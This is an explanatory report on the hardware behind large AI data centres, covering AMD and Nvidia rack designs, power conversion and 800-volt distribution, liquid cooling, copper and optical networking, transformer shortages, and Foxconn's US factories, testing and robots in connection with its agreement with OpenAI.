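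Helios has about 31 TB of HBM, 50% more than the Vera Rubin rack. That is roughly 430 GB per accelerator, so the 1 TB model in the earlier example would fit on three accelerators instead of four. However, the links between accelerators may be weaker. The first systems run UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, over Ethernet, the common networking standard. Ethernet's drawbacks could limit performance, according to Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*.

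The Helios rack's frame follows Open Rack Wide, a specification from the Open Compute Project, in which companies share designs for data centre hardware. The frame is wider than usual, while Nvidia's rack is single-width. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia has also standardised its Vera Rubin rack through the project, including how the rack should be shipped. Both racks can therefore follow open standards without accepting each other's trays.

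Open standards make it easier for several manufacturers to build compatible equipment. They also let operators plan floor space, power and cooling connections before choosing a supplier. For OpenAI and Foxconn, a family of racks that share power units, cooling parts and software seems more realistic than one frame for every chip. A universal frame would have to meet the highest demands of every board, which would make it heavier and more expensive than most buyers need.

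Foxconn's work with Intel could add another family of chips. On 4 June 2026, Liu and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, signed a memorandum of understanding in Taipei. Such a memorandum is usually no more binding than a letter of intent. The companies did not disclose the deal's value, any customers or a launch date, according to *Foxconn and Intel team up to build AI systems* (Lee, 2026).

Foxconn said the two companies would explore racks based on Intel's Xeon CPUs and designs for AI accelerators. They also plan to work on fast links, liquid cooling and telemetry (automatic reporting of a machine's condition), and to look at designing custom chips. A multi-vendor rack for OpenAI would need much of this. The memorandum makes it more plausible that Foxconn wants to work with several chipmakers, but agreeing to "explore" designs is a weak commitment, and neither company has linked the work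 to OpenAI.

### How much Nvidia leaves to the manufacturer

Nvidia offers its racks in two main forms. DGX systems are complete products that Nvidia integrates itself. MGX is a reference design, a detailed pattern that other companies can use for their own products. More than 80 partners support it.

Nvidia has already decided most of what determines the performance of its Vera Rubin MGX rack, including the GPUs, the CPUs, the NVLink switches and the way the trays connect. A manufacturer that changed these would lose much of the design's benefit and have to test the new combination itself. Nvidia allows more choice in its eight-GPU system, where server makers can pair the GPUs with other companies' CPUs and choose the memory. However, that system has far fewer GPUs connected by fast links.

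Foxconn has more freedom in how it builds the rack. At Foxconn's technology event on 30 October 2026, Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said that Nvidia had made the compute tray fully modular and that Foxconn had then automated all of its assembly, according to Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In this practical form of co-design, a chip company can leave out a cable because it slows the signal or takes up space, and the manufacturer knows whether a robot could have fitted it.

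Foxconn also has scope to contribute to the equipment around the rack. Harris described modules the size of shipping containers that Foxconn and Nvidia had developed together, with the computers, power equipment and storage already inside. The modules are meant to cut the time needed to develop a data centre from months to weeks. For this work, OpenAI's experience of running large sites could be more useful than its knowledge of models, because delays and early faults often arise where systems from different suppliers connect.

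AMD gives server makers more choice over what goes inside the rack. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American server maker, plans to equip AMD's Helios rack with an Ethernet switch it designed with Broadcom, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*. Foxconn could do something similar for OpenAI in an AMD rack, but not in an Nvidia rack, which uses NVLink. OpenAI's own accelerator, Jalapeño, should allow the most freedom, since OpenAI can influence the chip as well as the rack.

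## Power, cooling, cabling and networking equipment

Besides racks, Foxconn agreed to make cabling, networking, cooling and power equipment in the United States, though OpenAI published no specifications for any of it. The designs depend on one another. Copper links require the GPUs to sit close together, so the rack needs thick conductors or a higher voltage to deliver enough power, and it needs liquid cooling.

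### From the grid to the chip

A large campus receives electricity at more than 100,000 volts and must reduce it to about one volt for its processors. The table shows the electricity's path through a typical campus and is based mainly on the design in NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*.

| Equipment | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
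| Substation transformer | Alternating current (AC) above 100,000 volts | AC at 34,500 volts | The insulation breaks down |
| Switchgear | AC at 34,500 volts | The same voltage on separate circuits | A breaker stays closed during a fault, or opens without one |
| Smaller transformer | AC at 34,500 volts | AC at 415 or 480 volts | The coils overheat |
| Power shelf in the rack | AC at 415 or 480 volts | Direct current (DC) at 54 volts | A power supply burns out |
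| Converters in the tray | DC at 54 volts | DC at about one volt | A converter fails and the tray stops |

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the other. The ratio of turns sets the ratio of voltages, so reducing 34,500 volts to 480 takes about 72 turns on the first coil for each turn on the second. Switchgear holds the circuit breakers that divide the supply and cut off a faulty section.

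A power shelf is a rectifier, which turns alternating current into the direct current that chips need. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists six power supplies with a combined output of 110 kilowatts (kW). The shelf needs all six for its full output, so a Vera Rubin rack includes a spare shelf. The rack has four shelves and can run on three, which together supply 330 kW.

Published power figures for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack differ widely. Nvidia lists 330 kW, but Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies cooling for 227 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kW. The highest figure appears to be what the power equipment can deliver with one shelf out of service, and the lower ones seem closer to what the rack draws.

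At 227 kW per rack, and with the same allowance for other computing equipment as before, one gigawatt supports about 3,900 Vera Rubin racks, compared with 6,300 GB300 racks. Operators may fit in more by limiting each rack's power. Nvidia's example campus has 1,536 GPU racks and a load of 240 megawatts (MW) for computing and its mechanical equipment, or about 156 kW per rack, so most racks there would have to run well below their maximum.

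Backup equipment covers some parts of Nvidia's reference campus better than others. The central network and its cooling have standby generators, two more than the load requires. The cooling plant for the GPUs has no uninterruptible power supply (batteries that take over at once), so if the grid fails, the water already in the pipes has to absorb the heat until backup power arrives. An operator can accept this more easily for training, which can resume from a saved copy of the model, than for a service answering users.

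Training causes a different problem for the grid. Thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in step. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* cites the company's joint research with Microsoft and OpenAI on these oscillations. Few companies have as much experience with this problem as OpenAI, so it is one of the more useful subjects OpenAI could teach Foxconn's power engineers.

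Capacitors absorb the fastest of these swings. *800 VDC Architecture*, by Huntington and Tu, describes new power equipment for Nvidia in which each power supply stores 1,200 joules. Six of them hold 7,200 joules, enough to supply a shelf's full 110 kW for about 0.07 seconds. Optional batteries can supply 80 kW for a minute. Lockwood, who photographed a prototype of Nvidia's planned Kyber rack, thinks its batteries are more for protecting upstream equipment from these swings than for keeping the rack running during power cuts.

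### Why designs are moving to 800 volts

The current in a conductor equals the power divided by the voltage, or I = P/V. For a rack that draws 120 kW:

120,000 watts ÷ 50 volts = 2,400 amperes

120,000 watts ÷ 800 volts = 150 amperes

The heat a conductor gives off rises with the square of the current, so one sixteenth of the current produces 1/256 of the heat in the same conductor. Designers usually give up part of this reduction to use thinner, cheaper conductors.

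Nvidia's racks now distribute power internally at 54 volts. The table shows the current that several racks would need at each voltage. The GB300 figure comes from a design by Vertiv, an American supplier of power and cooling equipment, described in ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform*. Nvidia announced the Kyber figure in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*.

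| Rack | Power | Current at 54 volts | Current at 800 volts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GB300 NVL72 | Up to 142 kW | 2,600 A | 178 A |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | About 227 kW | 4,200 A | 284 A |
| Kyber, as announced | About 600 kW | 11,100 A | 750 A |
| Possible later rack | 1,000 kW | 18,500 A | 1,250 A |

Power shelves also take up rack space. Four of them fill 12 of the 48 units of height in GIGABYTE's rack. A 600 kW rack would need six shelves and a spare, which would fill 21 units and leave much less room for computing. Moving the rectifiers out of the rack and supplying it with 800-volt direct current frees most of that space.

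Huntington and Tu describe three ways to do this:

- A power rack stands beside the compute racks, takes the building's ordinary AC supply and puts out about 660 kW at 800 volts. Nvidia planned to start production in the third quarter of 2026.
- A power centre at the end of a row supplies up to 2 MW. Nvidia expects the first installations in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest.
- A power block of about 4.8 MW, in a container outside the building, supplies a larger group of racks.

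In the near term, a shelf in the compute rack converts the 800-volt supply to 54 volts, so the trays can stay the same. Nvidia's Kyber rack is meant to convert 800 volts to 12 in a single step beside the GPU.

NVIDIA estimates that an 800-volt line can carry 85% more power than a 415-volt AC line through conductors of the same size, and that it needs 45% less copper. It also estimates that overall power efficiency improves by up to 5%. NVIDIA is promoting the change, but the copper saving follows from the physics. The efficiency gain depends more on which equipment the new system replaces.

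Direct current is harder to interrupt safely than alternating current, which falls to zero twice in every cycle. When a contact comes loose, current can jump the gap as an arc, and these zero points help the arc go out. Mechanical breakers can take about 20 milliseconds to clear a fault. Solid-state breakers, which use semiconductors, take less than one millisecond, but their wider use still depends on supply, certification and cost, according to Huntington and Tu. Nvidia's 800-volt connectors have a lock that cuts the power before it releases the plug.

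More than 80 companies are building equipment to the new specifications, according to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. But Foxconn would be unwise to give up the older equipment, because Nvidia still treats AC as the default and its next 54-volt design should support up to 570 kW per rack. The need for 800 volts becomes pressing with racks like Kyber, which is rumoured to be delayed, so the timing is uncertain.

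### How liquid cooling works

A rack turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. A cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits on each processor and passes the heat to a liquid. Manifolds, which are pipes with many outlets, deliver cool liquid to the trays and collect the warm liquid. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a coolant made of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, a common antifreeze. In a Rubin system, the coolant can enter at up to 45 °C and leave at about 55 °C.

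The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. Heat passes through thin metal walls into a loop of building water. The two liquids are kept separate because dirt from the building's pipes could block the narrow channels in the cold plates. The building water then goes to dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators with fans.

The amount of liquid a rack needs depends on its heat and on how much the liquid may warm up:

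flow = heat ÷ (specific heat × temperature rise)

The specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree, about 4.19 kilojoules for water. For a 120 kW rack and a rise of 10 °C:

120 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kilograms, or 2.9 litres, of water per second

Glycol carries slightly less heat than water, so the water-glycol mixture has to flow about 5% faster than pure water would. Nvidia's reference campus requires at least 1.5 litres a minute for each kilowatt, or 3 litres a second for this rack, which is close to the formula's result. The same rule gives 5.7 litres a second for a 227 kW rack. Removing 120 kW with air at the same temperature rise would take about 10,000 litres a second, so fans are no longer practical.

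Doubling the liquid's temperature rise would halve the flow and allow smaller pumps and pipes. But the last chips the liquid reaches would run hotter, or the liquid would have to enter at a lower temperature, which costs more to produce. Nvidia chose 45 °C because outdoor air is below that temperature almost everywhere, so dry coolers can cool the liquid for most of the year without mechanical chillers.

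Nvidia estimates that this can reduce a data centre's cooling water use from about 2.6 million US gallons per megawatt per year to almost none. The higher figure is for cooling towers, which evaporate water, and the saving applies only in favourable climates. Nvidia's reference campus still includes chillers, which a site in Arizona will need more often than one in Scotland.

Cooling can fail if a pump stops, a channel is blocked or coolant leaks. A stopped pump leaves very little time to respond. If a 227 kW rack and its pipes held 50 litres of coolant (an assumed figure), the coolant would warm by more than 1 °C every second. GIGABYTE's CDU therefore has a spare pump and a second power feed. It can remove 1,800 kW, enough for seven racks at 240 kW each, so a total failure could stop all seven.

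Leaks put liquid close to live electrical parts. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Young, 2025) shows a control system that reports leaks by tray and by rack, and can request that the building cut off a rack's liquid and electricity. Rack makers and building engineers have to agree on these signals in advance, or one system may detect a leak while the other keeps pumping.

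Cooling parts cost little compared with the rack they protect. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* puts them at about $50,000 for a GB300 rack and $56,000 for its successor. The parts for a GB300 rack cost little more than 1% of the rack's estimated $4 million price. Saving a few thousand dollars on cold plates therefore makes little sense if it raises the risk of a leak.

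### Copper, fibre and switches

The fast NVLink network inside each rack runs over copper. The slower network that links the racks to one another, to storage and to external networks runs mostly over optical fibre.

A copper cable carries data as an electrical signal, which weakens with distance, especially at higher data rates. At the speeds inside a Vera Rubin rack, a plain cable works up to roughly two metres. It needs no power supply and has few parts that can fail, although a bent pin or a loose connector can still break a link.

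Over longer distances, a transceiver turns the electrical signal into light, and another at the far end of the fibre turns it back. Light can travel hundreds of metres with little loss, but transceivers use power, cost more than copper cables and contain lasers that wear out. Dust on the end of a fibre can also block or weaken the signal.

At large sites, technicians may have to replace parts every day even if failures are rare. Nvidia's example campus has 110,592 GPUs. If each has two optical links to the nearest switches, with a transceiver at both ends, the campus needs about 440,000 transceivers for these links. If 1% failed each year, technicians would replace about 12 a day, not counting those on links between switches.

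Nvidia's policy is to use optics only where it cannot use copper, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*. They describe an earlier concept that joined 576 GPUs with optical links, but the cost of the transceivers made the system uneconomical. For Nvidia's rack of 256 CPUs, the designers instead packed the processors tightly enough for copper to reach all of them and put the switches in the middle to keep the cables short. The dense rack needs liquid cooling, but Patel and colleagues judge that the savings on optics more than pay for it.

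Copper connections are nearing their limits, however. Nvidia's Kyber rack is meant to connect 144 GPUs through midplanes, large circuit boards that replace a cable spine. According to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed problems with the midplanes for Kyber's reported delay. To connect more GPUs, Nvidia plans to link eight racks with co-packaged optics, which place the optical parts next to the switch chip. This saves power by shortening the electrical signal's path, but a failed optical part is harder to replace because it is no longer in a plug that a technician can pull out. Patel and colleagues expect the first such system, with 576 of the coming Rubin Ultra GPUs, to appear only in small volumes for testing.

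A switch receives data on one port, reads its address and sends the data out on another. The switches nearest the racks connect to a central group called the spine, so data can travel between any two racks in a few steps. If one switch fails, traffic can usually take another path, but with less capacity. In training, a slow link can hold up thousands of GPUs waiting for the same result.

Fibre length affects the shape of the building. Nvidia limits the fibres between GPU racks and the spine to 500 metres, so its reference campus has the network rooms in the middle. For sites where the fibres would exceed this limit, Nvidia suggests an H-shaped building. Cable makers and builders therefore need to plan together early.

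### What Foxconn makes and what it buys

Foxconn designs liquid cooling and power components itself, through the business group that also serves governments and corporate customers, while its subsidiary Foxconn Industrial Internet concentrates on servers for large cloud companies. DIGITIMES's *鴻海 AI 世界先行棋* (2026), a Taiwanese feature based on interviews with Foxconn managers, describes this division of work and lists boards, modules, servers, network equipment and complete racks among the products that Foxconn designs and integrates.

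For heavier electrical equipment, Foxconn relies more on partners, and each relationship is different:

- Foxconn and TECO, a Taiwanese maker of motors and electrical equipment, are linked by shareholdings and look for business abroad together.
- Mitsubishi Electric supplies equipment jointly with Foxconn, and the two are researching new energy technology.
- Foxconn wants to manufacture prefabricated power equipment for Schneider Electric of France, and is considering joint development of the next generation.

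The Schneider plan fits Foxconn's usual business best, since Foxconn would build another company's design in large numbers. Other companies may therefore own the designs of power systems that Foxconn makes in the United States. Most of a rack's components, including the key chips, come from many other suppliers, even when the rack is built in an American factory.

Foxconn also sells modular data centres, which are built in sections at a factory and connected on site. According to DIGITIMES, the designs can scale from megawatts to gigawatts, and Foxconn has integration centres in Taiwan, North America, Europe and India. Foxconn tests the equipment at server, rack and data-centre level, and uses Nvidia's software to simulate a site before and during operation.

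A one-gigawatt site would need about 208 of the 4.8 MW power blocks that Huntington and Tu describe. That is enough to justify a production line, and repetitive work of this kind suits a contract manufacturer. Factory work is also easier to inspect than work on a building site. However, each module has to fit on a lorry, and any design mistake is repeated in every copy.

### How long buyers wait

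The longest documented waits are for large transformers. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) gives an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. A data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer who orders the transformer on the first day of construction will probably finish the building before the transformer arrives.

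Those averages date from a Wood Mackenzie survey in the second quarter of 2025, according to 中财网's *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. More recent accounts suggest little improvement. In November 2026, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported that an order for a large transformer could take more than three years. Dunlop's *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (2026) cites analysts at the consulting firm PwC who report waits of up to four years. These figures are for the worst cases, so they don't show that the average has risen.

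The transformer shortage begins with the special magnetic steel used in the cores, which only Cleveland-Cliffs makes in the United States. American buyers import about 80% of their large power transformers. Manufacturers are spending nearly $2 billion on new North American capacity, but 中财网 doesn't expect it to open until around 2028. Bushings, the insulated parts that carry current through a transformer's casing, have lead times of about two years, according to *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026).

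The evidence on switchgear and other electrical equipment is less direct. Hubbell, an American supplier, reported in October 2026 that its sales of electrical equipment to data centres had risen by more than 80% in a year, which exceeded its expectations (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). The increase shows that demand is very strong but also that equipment is reaching customers, and it does not measure how long they waited.

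Qualification testing can limit the supply of coolant distribution units (CDUs) as much as factory capacity does. Nvidia keeps a list of CDUs that have passed its tests, some of which are available only as samples. A new American factory would help OpenAI only once its products had passed such tests. Foxconn's experience with racks should help, since it already has to test the cooling and the computers together.

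Foxconn can probably do more to ease shortages of power shelves, CDUs, manifolds and cables than of large transformers. OpenAI's phrase "power systems" could include transformers, but neither company has said so. Prefabricated modules can shorten on-site work, but they still need a grid connection. Some buyers deal with the wait for equipment by ordering it before they have a customer. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub.

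With an average lead time of 128 weeks, a transformer ordered on the day of the OpenAI–Foxconn announcement would arrive in May 2028. By then, Nvidia plans to have released at least two more generations of chips after the GB300. Transformer buyers have to decide how much power a site will need long before its racks exist, so a reliable forecast from OpenAI would be especially useful to them.

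## Where and how Foxconn builds racks in the United States

Foxconn's main American site for AI servers is Houston, Texas. It also has factories in Wisconsin, Ohio and California, and its rotating chief executive, Michael Chiang, told investors in August 2026 that production would expand in all four states, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai's 2026 capex to focus on AI expansion* (2026). Most of the chips and many of the boards still come from abroad, so building a rack in the United States mainly means assembling imported parts, testing the rack and delivering it.

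### From circuit board to finished rack

A rack begins as a set of bare circuit boards. One machine prints solder paste onto each board, others place the chips and thousands of smaller parts, and an oven melts the solder to attach the parts. Cameras and X-ray machines then check the joints, including those hidden under the chips. Nvidia's GPUs and CPUs go onto their superchip boards at this stage, so the boards already account for much of a rack's value when they reach the rack factory.

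Workers or robots then fasten the boards to a tray, press cold plates onto the processors, add network cards and connect the power and cooling. On Foxconn's newest lines, machines do all of this. Liu said the company could make one Vera Rubin tray a minute without human intervention, according to Taiwan News, citing Nikkei Asia.

According to the same article, Huang said that a whole rack now takes five minutes to assemble, but this is probably Nvidia's figure for a tray. A line that takes five minutes per tray can still finish one every minute if it works on five at once. Running day and night at this pace, it would make 10,080 trays a week, enough for 560 racks with 18 compute trays each.

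In the next step, rack integration, technicians install the power shelves, coolant manifolds and cable spine in the frame, then slide in the compute and switch trays. The power, coolant and data connectors at the back of each tray must all line up at once, and technicians may not notice a bent pin until the rack is running.

Manufacturers usually test the pipes for leaks with gas before adding coolant. They fill the pipes with nitrogen or helium under pressure, close the valves and watch for a drop in pressure. The temperature needs time to settle first, because a change of 1 °C alters the gas pressure by about 0.3%, which can hide a small leak or look like one. If the pressure holds, technicians fill the system with coolant and check it again with the pumps running.

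Technicians then test the rack under power. They update the software built into its parts and run heavy calculations on all the GPUs together. Some faults appear only under these conditions, such as a cold plate that touches its chip unevenly or a link that makes errors once it is warm. The technicians replace the faulty tray and repeat at least part of the test. Finding a fault in the factory is much cheaper than finding it in a data centre, where the spare parts and the people who built the rack may be far away.

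A finished rack weighs nearly two tons and contains thousands of connections that vibration can loosen, so it must travel in a shock-absorbing crate. The data centre needs doors large enough and floors strong enough for it. Racks built in Houston can reach most American sites by lorry, which avoids the air freight or weeks at sea needed to bring them from Taiwan.

At its technology event in October 2026, Foxconn argued that doing more of the work in the factory reduces the work needed at the data centre. EconoTimes' *Foxconn Puts Factory Integration at Center of AI Infrastructure Push* (2026) reports an Nvidia estimate that installation could take as little as 14 days at prepared sites. These sites already have power and cooling, which usually take far longer to install.

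### Assembly levels and where the work happens

Server makers number the stages of assembly from level 1 (L1) to level 12 (L12). Companies define some levels differently, but the later ones mean much the same across the industry. The last column gives the most likely locations for a rack that Foxconn builds for an American customer.

| Level | What is complete at the end | Where the work most likely happens |
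|---|---|---|
| L1–L5 | Single parts, then an empty chassis | Mostly Asia, some in Mexico |
| L6 | A chassis with its main board, fans and cables | Taiwan or Mexico, some in the United States |
| L7–L9 | The same with cards, storage, memory and processors | Taiwan, Mexico or the United States |
| L10 | A complete, tested server or tray | The United States, Mexico or Taiwan |
| L11 | A complete, tested rack | The United States or Mexico |
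| L12 | Several connected racks with their software | The factory or the data centre |

The scheme originated with ordinary servers, in which a technician plugs processors and memory into sockets at L7 to L9. It fits AI racks less well because the most expensive chips are already on the board when tray assembly begins. A factory that does only L10 and L11 work can therefore ship racks worth millions of dollars each while adding only a small part of that value.

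Liu has said that the American factories will serve the American market and the Taiwanese ones the rest of the world, according to Culpium's *Foxconn Reconnecting With its Past is the Future America Needs*, an opinion article from November 2025. The article also says that no assembler of Nvidia's AI servers, including Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta, makes them in China. Mexico complicates the division between American and Taiwanese factories, because Foxconn announced a large plant there in 2024 for Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico*, treats the United States and Mexico as parts of the same expansion.

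Some of the board work has moved to Texas, where Wistron, a Taiwanese rival of Foxconn, opened a plant in Fort Worth on 21 July 2026. The plant makes GB300 superchip boards. It covers 324,000 square feet, and Vera Rubin boards will follow, according to Evertiq's *Wistron opens Texas facility to produce Nvidia AI systems* (2026). Press accounts disagree about the cost. Stanciuc's *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips* (2026) puts the cost of this plant alone at $700 million, while Evertiq describes the plant as part of a combined investment of that size.

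Lee (2026), in *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant*, calls the Wistron plant the first American mass-production plant of any of Nvidia's manufacturing partners. Foxconn was already making servers for Nvidia in Houston by then, so the description probably refers to boards. If Foxconn gets the superchips for its racks from Wistron, the description also suggests that its American supply is only a few months old.

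Q-Edge, a Foxconn subsidiary in Houston, asked the US government in December 2025 for permission to manufacture in a foreign-trade zone, an area with special customs rules. The Foreign-Trade Zones Board's notice, *Foreign-Trade Zone (FTZ) 84, Notification of Proposed Production Activity* (2025), lists the goods Q-Edge proposes to make, including servers and server motherboards, and the parts it proposes to import.

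The imports include bare circuit boards, solder paste, resistors, capacitors, memory chips and processors. A factory needs these only if it solders its own boards. But the list also includes finished server boards, which leaves Q-Edge the option of importing them instead. The notice is a request and doesn't prove that production has started. It also covers laptops, phones and smartwatches, which suggests that Q-Edge listed everything it might want to make.

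Foxconn intends to do more of the early stages of production in the United States. Liu said in October 2026 that it would move further up the supply chain to serve American customers, according to 凤凰网's *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场，产能已被预订一空* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC interview. Because American production costs are high, Foxconn will start with higher-margin products, such as AI racks and data centre equipment. The OpenAI agreement covers almost the same products. Cheaper parts, such as brackets and small connectors, will probably stay abroad the longest unless machines can make them with very little labour.

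### Why testing needs so much electricity

A factory that tests AI racks needs about as much power as a small data centre. The number of racks on test at once is the factory's daily output multiplied by the days each rack spends on test. A factory that builds 1,000 racks a week finishes about 143 a day. If each is tested for two days, about 286 are running at once, and at 130 kW each they draw about 37 MW.

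The table shows other cases, with assumed test times because manufacturers keep theirs private and adjust them for each customer. The two power levels are close to those of a GB300 rack and a Vera Rubin rack.

| Racks built per week | Days on test | Racks on test at once | Power at 130 kW each | Power at 227 kW each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 1 | 71 | 9 MW | 16 MW |
| 1,000 | 1 | 143 | 19 MW | 32 MW |
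| 1,000 | 2 | 286 | 37 MW | 65 MW |
| 2,000 | 2 | 571 | 74 MW | 130 MW |

Cooling adds to these figures because the test hall also needs pumps, heat exchangers and outdoor coolers. At the rate given earlier of 750,000 homes per gigawatt, 65 MW would supply nearly 49,000 homes.

The move to denser racks can therefore cut a factory's output even if assembly gets faster. A site with 37 MW for testing can test 1,000 GB300 racks a week at two days each, but only about 570 Vera Rubin racks. Foxconn can shorten the tests, run some of them below full power or get a larger grid connection. Shorter tests let more faults through to the customer, and a larger connection may require one of the transformers that already take more than two years to arrive.

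This makes old industrial sites more attractive than their buildings alone would. A former car plant, such as the one in Lordstown, Ohio, already has a large electricity supply. In Wisconsin, the regional transmission company built a substation for a display factory that Foxconn never completed as planned.

### The Texas factories

Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston that make AI servers for Nvidia, and Liu said on 30 October 2026 that the company needed to expand further, AsiaOne reported. Foxconn used Nvidia's simulation software to design one of its Houston projects, a plant of 242,287 square feet (about 22,500 square metres), according to the technology site TechInformed. Engineers can use the simulation to test the layout and move production lines or robots before installing them.

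The Q-Edge plant makes servers for Apple's data centres. A Foxconn affiliate bought the buildings for $142 million in 2025, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026). Foxconn is spending another $71.9 million on an expansion of about 74,000 square feet, which should be complete in early 2027. Apple also plans to make Mac Mini computers in Houston. This spending shows that Foxconn can find American work outside Nvidia's racks, but it doesn't directly add capacity that OpenAI could use.

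Foxconn is one of several Taiwanese electronics makers investing in Texas. Wang (2026) reports in *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* that eight of them have disclosed about $2.9 billion of factory purchases and investment plans in the state since January 2024. That is nearly half of their commitments to American factory sites, which total around $6 billion. The other manufacturers' presence should help Foxconn find suppliers, but they will also compete with it for technicians and electricity.

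Foxconn has announced its job figures mostly for the country as a whole. Liu said at a forum in Washington that its American workforce would grow from 8,000 to more than 10,000 by the end of 2026, Taiwan News (2026) reported. He said Foxconn had 50 locations in 18 states. About five months earlier, in autumn 2025, Foxconn had reported "more than 40 facilities across 12 states", according to WFMJ's *Foxconn to use humanoid robots at Houston AI factory*. With 10,000 employees, the average location would have only about 200, so many must be offices, warehouses or small plants.

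### Wisconsin, Ohio and California

Foxconn makes servers and other data centre hardware in Racine County, Wisconsin, south of Milwaukee. In November 2025, the state's economic development agency approved a new expansion, in which Foxconn plans to invest $569 million and create 1,374 jobs over four years.

The Ohio site is the former car plant in Lordstown, which Foxconn sold in August 2025, though it still operates there. That month, Foxconn announced that it would make data centre equipment there with SoftBank as part of the Stargate programme, according to American Bazaar. Lordstown therefore has the clearest public link to OpenAI's data centres of any Foxconn site in the United States, although the link is through SoftBank and Foxconn announced the plan three months before its agreement with OpenAI.

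Chiang named Ohio among the states where Foxconn would expand but gave no separate budget or output for Lordstown. A plan to expand is weaker evidence of production than Liu's count of six working buildings in Houston. Until Foxconn or SoftBank reports deliveries from Lordstown, it is safer to treat it as a site in preparation than as a large source of racks.

Foxconn also bought a factory in Santa Clara, California, in August 2026 for about NT$1.76 billion (roughly $55 million). 三立新聞網's *斥資逾17.5億！鎖定AI液冷機櫃商機 鴻海收購加州廠房*, a Taiwanese television news report, links the purchase to liquid-cooled AI racks. Manufacturing in Santa Clara is expensive, but Nvidia has its headquarters there. The site would suit prototypes and small first batches because Foxconn and Nvidia engineers could inspect a faulty rack on the same day.

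### Robots in the factory

Foxconn and Nvidia announced in October 2025 that the Houston plant would be among the first to use humanoid robots running Nvidia's GR00T model. They aimed to start in the first quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025). Tuddenham and Sahota (2026) reported in *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* that, according to a Foxconn engineer, the first group of "fewer than 10" robots would join a GB300 server line in mid-April.

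The robots Foxconn demonstrated have a human-like upper body on a wheeled base. They move parts and fasten screws. Wheels are cheaper and more stable than legs, which would add little on a flat factory floor.

By the end of October, Foxconn had more than 10 robots at its Texas factories, up from fewer than 10 six months earlier, according to Brand Cheng, the chairman of Foxconn Industrial Internet. That is still too few to make much difference to the labour needed in six factory buildings. The subsidiary had introduced two new models that month, one that lifts objects vertically and another that bends at the waist to load machines and assemble parts. Cheng said Foxconn would extend the robots beyond Texas, AsiaOne reported.

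Ordinary automation has done far more than humanoid robots. Liu said that production lines that once needed 30 to 40 workers now need five. A fixed machine that inserts the same board all day is faster than a humanoid and easier to maintain, and Foxconn's automated tray line depends on a tray that Nvidia designed for such machines. Humanoids are more useful for jobs between the machines, such as moving trays or handling a part that changes every few months, where a specialized machine would not pay for itself.

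Liu said another reason for automation is that the United States does not have enough of the experienced hardware engineers and technicians Foxconn used to depend on. Robots can do some of the assembly, but someone still has to find out why a rack failed its test. Foxconn uses AI for part of this diagnosis, and Yang Chiu-chin, the head of its AI software business, said the AI was 90% accurate, according to Taiwan News.

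Foxconn announced a second robotics project at almost the same time as the OpenAI agreement. It is forming a joint venture with Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to TechInformed, the venture will use AI-controlled robots for assembly, inspection and moving goods, and software to coordinate them across production lines. The companies disclosed no financial terms.

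Intrinsic's approach could suit AI racks particularly well because Nvidia changes its designs about once a year, and programming an industrial robot for a new task can take weeks. If software can adapt the robots more quickly, Foxconn can use the same equipment for several generations of hardware, or switch a line between Nvidia's trays and another company's. This would also help with OpenAI's plan for racks that use more kinds of chips. It is still unclear whether the venture can do this on a production line.

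### How many racks Foxconn can build

Lee (2025) reported that Foxconn could make 1,000 AI racks a week worldwide in November 2025 and that Liu expected the figure to rise in 2026. At the technology event a year later, Liu said capacity had doubled (三立新聞網, *HHTD26科技日今登場！《三立iNEWS》財經台 全台唯一獲鴻海獨家合作*, 2026). If he was counting from the 2025 figure, Foxconn can now make about 2,000 a week.

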